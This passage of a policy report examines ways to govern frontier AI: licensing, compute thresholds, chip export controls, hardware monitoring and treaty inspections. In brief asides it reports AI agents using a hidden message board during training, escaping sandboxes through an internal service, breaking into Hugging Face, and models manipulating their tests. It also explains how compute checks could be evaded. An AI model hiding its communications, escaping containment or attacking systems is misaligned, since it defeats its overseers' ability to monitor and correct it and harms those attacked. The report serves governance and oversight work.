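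If only 10% of sales come from certified countries, however, the ban costs $200 million a year, no more than compliance, and the developer has no commercial reason to give in. A company with a huge home market, or one that a government funds for military reasons, may be in this position. Certification would thus put strong pressure on a mid-sized country and much less on the United States or China. If both joined, few developers could afford to stay outside, but if neither did, the members would cut themselves off from most of the frontier industry.

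Parts of the ban would also be hard to enforce. Officials can find out who sells access to a model, but code written with a forbidden model looks like any other code. And the ban would punish the country without removing the danger, because agents can carry out attacks without an export permit, as they did against Hugging Face.

### Ways around a licence

The objection that companies and politicians raise most readily is that developers will relocate, but this risk is probably overrated in the short run. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and several hundred specialists, and cannot move them all in a few weeks. It would also gain little by moving if the licence covered sales as well as training, since it would still need approval to serve its old customers. The threat is greater over several years, because a developer can build its next data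 centre in whichever country has the weakest rules. Certification is designed to remove the advantage of doing so.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because once a developer publishes the weights, the regulator cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Before deciding whether to allow publication, the regulator should therefore test the model as a criminal would use it, with its safeguards removed and extra training added. Licensing would then work for domestic developers, but it does very little about weights published in a country without licensing. Governments could require websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which would slow the spread among law-abiding users but hardly hinder determined ones. The only real remedy is for every country able to produce such models to require a licence to publish them.

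Laws that apply only from the point of sale also miss models used only inside the company. The EU Act mostly covers models placed on the market and exempts research, while the Chinese rules cover public services. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require a licence. SAFE would require tests before internal deployment. Even these might have come too late for OpenAI, whose agents first used their hidden message board during a training run. The best solution is to license the developer as well as the model. To keep its permission to do frontier work, a company would have to maintain isolated test environments, monitoring and good security at all times, whatever it planned to sell.

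### When training becomes cheaper

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. By the third year, a developer could build it with compute far below the American threshold and also below the European one.

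Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted later substantial modifications as well as the original training run. This stops a developer from splitting one large run into two smaller ones. The EU Act lets the Commission change its threshold and designate equally capable models below it. Regulators could also add capability tests, in line with the experts who want several types of threshold.

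Revenue is a poor substitute because a test that spares start-ups paperwork would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has trained a dangerous model but has nothing to sell yet. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By contrast, the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, which have extra duties.

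None of these repairs changes the underlying trend. If the regulator lowers the threshold each year to keep up, it has to license more and more developers, eventually hundreds of companies and university groups. Licensing is practical while only a few organisations can build the models that worry people. It can allow time to prepare for wider access, but it is unlikely to prevent that access permanently.

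### Who judges the evidence

Licensing works only if the regulator has staff who can assess the applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for a federal release gate, concludes that the gate would be binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with each frontier release. An understaffed regulator would either delay every model or approve them without proper review, and competition with foreign rivals would make the second more tempting. A bigger budget would only partly solve this, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and a regulator that hires them may also adopt those companies' view of what is reasonable.

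Companies also try to shape the law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law. The draft would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

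*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, used almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The burden of proof matters more than the figures. If officials must show that a model could kill more than 50 people before they can stop it, they need better evidence than the developer, which knows the model far better than they do. Under a true licence, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptably low, and missing evidence would count against release.

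The bills differ on who should do the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would use independent verification organisations, and the White House's SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Private auditors can draw on a wider pool of experts, but an auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions. For so few companies, government assessment looks better, provided that the evaluators report to the regulator and rotate between laboratories so that they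 don't become too close to any one of them.

Liability offers some protection when the regulator makes a mistake. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company would have a reason to be careful after approval. A court can also judge the harm after it happens, when the evidence is much clearer. But liability is the weakest deterrent against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion would lose the same amount from an accident that costs $50 billion as from one that costs $5 trillion.

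## Control through AI chips

Licensing regulates what a developer may train or release. Chip controls apply earlier, by restricting who can obtain the hardware for frontier training. Some proposals would also have the chips report or limit how their owners use them.

Unlike a model's weights, an advanced chip cannot be copied, and only a handful of companies know how to run the factories that make them. Frontier training also needs a great many chips, usually counted in units of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, the largest data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and of 300,000 by June 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third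 quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

### Where the supply chain narrows

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which advocates an international halt to superintelligence, points out that the AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Server makers then assemble the chips and memory into servers, which cloud companies install and rent out.

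A government can intervene if one of these companies is on its territory. The Netherlands can withhold lithography machines, South Korea can withhold memory, and Taiwan can refuse to manufacture chips. The United States can act at several points because it is home to the main designers and the largest cloud companies, and it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

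Controls at the start of the supply chain are slow but lasting. A country that cannot buy lithography machines will struggle for years to make good chips, though it keeps the chips it already has. Closing a cloud account takes effect at once, but the customer may find another provider the same day.

Whether China is inside the coalition or is its target also matters a great deal. MIRI's team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies acted together, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Without China, the same controls mainly slow one rival. Most of the world's chips are already under American jurisdiction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

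### From export licences to remote disabling

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The table sorts six tools using these ratings, from mildest to strongest.

| Tool | In use | Prototype or existing parts | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Controls on chips and chipmaking machines | – | – |
| Customer checks | Cloud billing records, power to suspend accounts | Identity checks on large buyers of compute | Monitoring shared between cloud companies |
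| Registries | Analysis of customs data | Register of individual chips | Physical "fingerprints" that identify each chip |
| Location checks | – | Software that times a chip's replies | Tamper-resistant version inside the chip |
| Usage metering | – | Operation counters in existing chips | Tamper-resistant meters |
| Remote disabling | – | Commercial products that lock features until the customer pays | Off-switches for AI chips, joint control by several governments |

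An export licence is a single check at the point of sale. The seller names the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve or refuse the sale. The licence does not reveal whether the buyer later sends the chips elsewhere, and all the other tools are attempts to fill that gap.

Customer checks establish who is behind an order, including the owners of a shell company. A cloud company can also add up the chip-hours each customer uses and alert officials as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training runs. A customer can also split the work between providers. In one model that *Hardware-Level Governance* cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model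 that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Checks on buyers of physical chips have failed too. In a case that BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues allegedly used fake documents and dummy equipment to get past audits.

A registry would identify every advanced chip and record its owner from the factory to the scrapyard. The initial list could be fairly complete, since fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of this class in 2023. Officials could then routinely look for gaps like the one reported at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000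 went. Even with a registry, somebody would have to visit data centres to confirm that the listed chips were there.

Location checks would reduce the need for visits. They are one of several proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that report or limit how the chips are used. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, a smuggler would have to steal the key to make a distant chip look close. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate of under $1 million for setting up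 several dozen such servers and running them for several years. At that price, location checks look like the best value among the tools not yet in use. But they show only where a chip is, and its user may be in another country.

Usage metering tracks what a chip does. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. One more tamper-resistant design scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each block would use up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Neither design has a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years to deploy them widely enough.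 If the work started today, meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even a perfect meter measures only the number of operations, not their purpose. It could show that a training run had passed a compute threshold, but it would not have flagged the agents that broke into Hugging Face as unusual.

Remote disabling would require a chip to obtain a new digital licence periodically. Without one, the chip would stop working or, in one design, drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses similar technology to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The political problem is much harder, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Some designers would therefore require approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

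A government could probably break the mechanisms in its own chips one at a time, since a state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much to be plausible. A backdoor inserted at the factory is a more serious risk because it would affect every chip in a production run. *Hardware-Level Governance* concludes that the mechanisms need not be unbreakable, as long as tampering costs commercial users more than compliance and tampering by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find.

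### What earlier export controls achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it relented in July. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US government began in January 2026 to consider sales of stronger chips such as the H200 case by case, subject to conditions that include independent testing and checks on customers.

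*Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, the researchers took the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

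That agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. The analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk put the figure lower, at 452,000. Both estimates built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, so they are not independent.

Customs data are also consistent with chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia. Chinese records for the 15 months to June 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysian records show $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Malaysia has since required permits to ship American AI chips. In October it intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia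 intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

The controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling but still have an effect. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, smuggling has increased its supply by half. But those chips are only about 3% of the world's stock, and China still has far less computing power than the United States.

Their effect on models is harder to establish. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, and The Decoder reports that CAISI thinks the gap is widening. The broadcaster DW, by contrast, says the gap has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. The commentator scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35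 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than a developer's own results, although CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls.

Chip controls are not necessarily the cause of the gap of several months, because Chinese developers also have much less money. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At best, the controls have given the United States some extra months. They have not slowed American developers, so they provide very incomplete protection against the dangers of frontier AI in general.

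### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, decided that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Guidance from BIS (2026) in May covered chips destined for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it did not cover companies that rented chips in someone else's data centre, because they do not buy the chips.

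The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls, as BIS (2026) explained when releasing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based there.
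- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

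The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, that many chips would take over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese developer can no longer rent a frontier cluster from a data centre that obeys the rule, but it might rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites.

Enforcement depends on identifying the real customer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists opaque corporate ownership as one feature of the trade in restricted chips. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

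### Registering only new chips

Adding identities or meters to millions of installed chips would be difficult, so a registry might cover only new ones. The old chips would then matter less as the total grew. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, then after t years:

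unregistered share = 1 / 2.5^t

The share is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

This calculation assumes that growth stays constant, no chips retire and owners register every new chip. It also applies a growth rate for sales to the total stock, which is correct only if sales have grown steadily for a long time. The approximation seems reasonable, since Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which would leave 38% unregistered after one year and 15% after two. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, which would leave 30% and 9%.

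Slower growth in chip sales would raise the unregistered share most. If annual sales stayed at the level of the year before registration began, the share would still be about 63% after one year and 45% after two. If a tenth of new chips escaped the registry, the share after two years would be 24% instead of 16%, and it could never fall below 10%. Retiring worn-out chips would lower the share, because they would mostly be old, unregistered ones.

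Percentages also don't show how much computing power remains outside the system. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If governments had begun registering new chips then, the older chips would still exist two years later. They could fill 600 clusters of 25,000, each able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Registering new chips would help to control models that need far more compute than today's, but to control today's models, governments would have to register old chips too, starting with the largest data centres.

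### Objections to chip controls

The most serious objection to chip controls is that AI needs less hardware every year, a trend that also erodes compute thresholds. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Developers can also use a large model to train a much smaller one that keeps many of its abilities. Defenders of chip controls can reply that efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, and that chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once. Stewart cites an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents at a time. A state with a twentieth of those chips could run only about a twentieth as many agents.

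This is a good reply if the worry is a race to superintelligence or a huge workforce of AI agents, but a poor one if a single cheap model can do the damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe tests in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No plausible chip control would prevent a criminal from spending that much.

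China may also learn to make the chips itself. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites one assessment that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Strict controls may speed this up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a market. The usual response is to also restrict chipmaking machines, which are harder to replace than chips, and to enforce moderate rules consistently. This may delay China, but if it does become self-sufficient, only a regime that includes it can work. Meters and off-switches take so long to develop that the opportunity to impose them could pass before they are ready.

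Distributed training mainly threatens tools that detect large clusters. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such run exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 280 times as many, and it is unclear whether distributed methods can keep up with the frontier. Distributed training also still requires chips, so a registry would still show who owned them.

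Surveillance is another worry. Records of computing use can expose trade secrets and private activities, and a corrupt government could misuse them, for instance to deny critics computing power. Collecting less information partly addresses this. Officials can learn that a customer used 20,000 chips for three months without seeing any data or code, and a registry can leave out small users. More powerful tools are more dangerous when misused, which is a good reason to prefer registries and location checks to off-switches.

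Finally, controls provoke retaliation and impose costs on third countries. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the new US rule took effect (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). In Malaysia, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres were on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Affected countries have a reason to look for other suppliers, and some may challenge the controls under trade law.

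Under the MIRI team's proposal, countries that join a coalition would get access to supervised computing clusters and help with the costs. That would make membership more attractive to a country like Malaysia. But China would want a say in the rules and some assurance that they bind American developers too, and export controls provide neither.

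## A treaty with inspections

Under a treaty with inspections, frontier AI development continues, but governments accept binding limits and let outsiders verify that they keep them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such agreements into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical means of detecting a breach.

### From declaration to penalty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that governments would repeat at regular intervals. Companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would first declare where the chips are and what they run on them. For a training run, they would also declare the code, the data and the finished weights, which they would submit in a protected form that inspectors can test but not copy.

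Between visits, cameras and sensors record what happens in the data centres. Inspectors then compare the records and the equipment with the declarations. They have to establish four things:

- the declared work happened as the company described it
- that work complied with the rules
- the declared data centres did no other large job
- the country has no large data centre that it failed to declare

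A state that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it would hide a data centre and face a 20% risk of detection.

Many findings will be ambiguous. A data centre may use more electricity than its declared work requires because someone is running a secret job, or because its engineers wrote inefficient code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks and, if doubts remain, require the operator to pause the machines. A refusal can count as evidence of a breach, as it does in nuclear inspections. Governments must also work out who is responsible for a breach. If the host government reported it, that government was probably not responsible.

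The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the governments decide whether and how to punish them. Under an AI treaty, governments could impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies, stop complying themselves or, at the extreme, attack the data centre involved. Each of these responses also hurts whoever uses it, so they work best as threats that nobody has to carry out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left to future research the question of how severe the response to each kind of breach should be.

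### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a set of rules for such a treaty in March 2025, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty is conditional in the sense that developers may go beyond a compute threshold as long as the risk stays acceptable. A network of government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it. Above it, developers would face several audits:

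- Public evaluators test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
- Accredited private auditors check how well the developer protects its weights and computers.
- Private auditors also examine how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously, much as the IAEA reads documents and interviews staff at nuclear plants.

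If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's members would have to make sure the developer paused work on it. The rules would cover both civilian and military models, and the United States and China would both have to join.

These audits take place during development, so an auditor checking OpenAI's sandboxes might have noticed the internal service that the agents used to escape in summer 2026.

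The treaty's weakest point is the decision to pass or fail the model. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be confident that the risk is acceptable, which puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of core damage in a new reactor below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, and the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds instead because researchers still understand AI safety too poorly to build an agreement around safety cases.

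An institute might therefore fail a model for lack of evidence, and the developer's government could call the decision political. The proposal also does not specify what would end a pause or what happens if one country's institute passes a model that another's would fail. The outcome of such a disagreement would depend partly on voting rules.

Scholefield and colleagues do not name a threshold, but they review proposals whose thresholds differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil would begin regulating at 10^21 FLOP, Bilge at 10^23, Trager and colleagues at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a single chip would reach the lowest threshold in 29 days, while reaching the highest in that time would take 10,000 chips.

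The choice of threshold largely determines whether inspectors can do their job. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and 3,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. Only PauseAI's threshold is high enough for those methods. A treaty with a threshold of 10^21 operations would send inspectors into university laboratories.

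Some rival proposals also set stricter limits on the largest models. Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban everyone from going beyond 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a ceiling that today's largest models exceed. The conditional treaty has no fixed ceiling and no exemption for a joint laboratory. Leading developers would find that easier to accept, but it makes the treaty's effectiveness depend on the quality of its audits.

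### Ways of checking a data centre

Counting the chips in a data centre gives its capacity but not how that capacity is being used. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that could show this use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers much of the same material. The table adds ordinary inspections to the six layers.

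| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, tampering, hidden rooms | Building layout, chip numbers | Ready | Short |
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model a chip ran | Everything on the chip, if an attacker breaks the security | Partly available, probably hackable | Several years for new features |
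| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Data passing between chips | Needs research | Months to a few years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared jobs do not explain | Power use, plus code and data for reruns | Early experiments | Months to a few years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an insider reports | Whatever the insider knows | Ready | Short |
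| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Whatever staff let slip | Ready | Short |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Anything the agency can steal | In use | None |

Inspectors could start ordinary visits now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that the strictest audits are not yet feasible. Those audits add destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

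Security features inside chips could give the most precise evidence. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, in which the chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. This lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test. The UK's institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But a hacked chip can send false reports, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. If existing chips prove insecure, their owners may have to replace them, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

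Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem because both sides can take them apart and examine them. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the declared job. This check does not work if the operator encrypts the data and keeps the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic, but somebody would still have to analyse the recordings.

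Power meters are simpler. Inspectors estimate total computing from electricity use, then rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that the results match. If the declared jobs do not add up to the total, the operator has left something out. But an operator could hide work within the estimate's margin of error. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide a job that uses 5,000 of them. In four months, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold.

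Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data centres today but could after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date and list many unsolved problems. A few years looks more realistic than several months. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements from a single Nvidia H200 chip, although they include training hidden inside ordinary work for users.

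Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to protect secrets. While the developer's machines work, they publish cryptographic commitments, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but let the developer prove later that the data has not been changed. The developer then loads the real data into a data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Agreed tests run there, only the results leave the building, and the operators delete the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. That would remove a major political obstacle, but a building that handles the weights of rival frontier models would be a very attractive target for spies.

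Methods that rely on people could start much sooner. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A whistleblower programme would give staff regular private contact with inspectors, and perhaps rewards. Interviews might expose inconsistent stories. Harack and colleagues doubt that either method would work well when the stakes are high, because a state can choose loyal staff for a secret project and keep inspectors away from everyone else who knows about it. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing.

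National intelligence agencies are probably the best hope of finding an undeclared data centre. Satellites may miss one that is underground or underwater, but its builders need contractors, equipment and power, and any of these can reveal it. The IAEA has often learned of breaches from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But an agency may keep quiet if sharing its evidence would expose a source.

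Governments can practise some of these methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established and remote video inspection as relatively established. Using them to enforce export controls would also test them for later agreements.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Many proposals take the IAEA as their model. Hatz reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

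The IAEA starts with material it can count. Operators declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors look for missing amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. They also use cameras, satellite images and swabs that pick up traces of undeclared work. Inspectors can count AI chips too, but a forbidden training run leaves no residue that a swab could detect.

The danger of AI is also harder to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted, and trained experts on either side could confirm the reading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent test that all experts would accept.

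The number of sites to inspect is less of a problem. The IAEA covers about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips was equal to some 15 million H100s, enough to fill 1,500 sites of 10,000 each. The number of sites with at least 10,000 was probably much lower, because the largest hold many times more. But inspections are labour-intensive, and the workload would grow steeply if developers learned to spread frontier training over many small sites.

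Data centres may also be easier to open to foreigners than missile bases. An inspector walking through a data centre sees racks and cables, which Harack and colleagues think reveal very little of value. Military data centres are harder to inspect because their locations are secret. One speculative solution is to seal the chips in a shipping container after a joint inspection. The owner could then move the container anywhere while its sensors continued to report.

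Military value is a bigger obstacle. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained an important weapon that had no substitute. Nuclear powers could give up biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones. Some works that Hatz reviews draw a related lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China would probably also see a treaty that froze an American lead in AI as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

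Private ownership complicates inspections but need not prevent them. Companies worry about trade secrets, a concern that helped keep inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in some countries constitutional limits on searches would apply. But the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into private chemical plants, and its members can demand an inspection of a suspected site. Negotiators needed decades to work out how to verify compliance with that convention.

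The IAEA's failures suggest where an AI treaty would be most likely to fail. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security services worked. Refusing an inspection is therefore a less reliable sign of guilt than it seems. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declaration in 1992, but other governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

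### How likely inspectors are to catch a breach

Inspections that often miss a breach can still add up to a serious risk for the cheat. Let p be the chance that one inspection detects a breach that is under way. Assume that the inspections are independent, so that a miss on one visit does not make a miss on the next more likely. The chance that at least one of n inspections detects the breach is then:

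P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 20%, four inspections have a 59% chance of success, eight have 83% and twelve have 93%.

Inspections help only if inspectors have enough time to catch a training run before it finishes. A four-month run would overlap with one or two quarterly visits, so the chance of catching it would be 20% or 36%. Monthly visits would raise the chance to 59%.

The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Suppose half of all breaches happen at declared sites, where each visit has a 40% chance of detecting the breach, and half at hidden sites that inspectors never visit. The average for a single visit is still 20%. But four visits now catch only 44% of breaches and twelve catch 50%, and further visits add almost nothing. A state that knew this would always use a hidden site. Spending on finding hidden sites would then do more good than spending on extra visits.

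### Whether rivals need to trust each other

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a treaty can work without trust. Perfect verification is impossible, but cheating only needs to be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. If these signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work.

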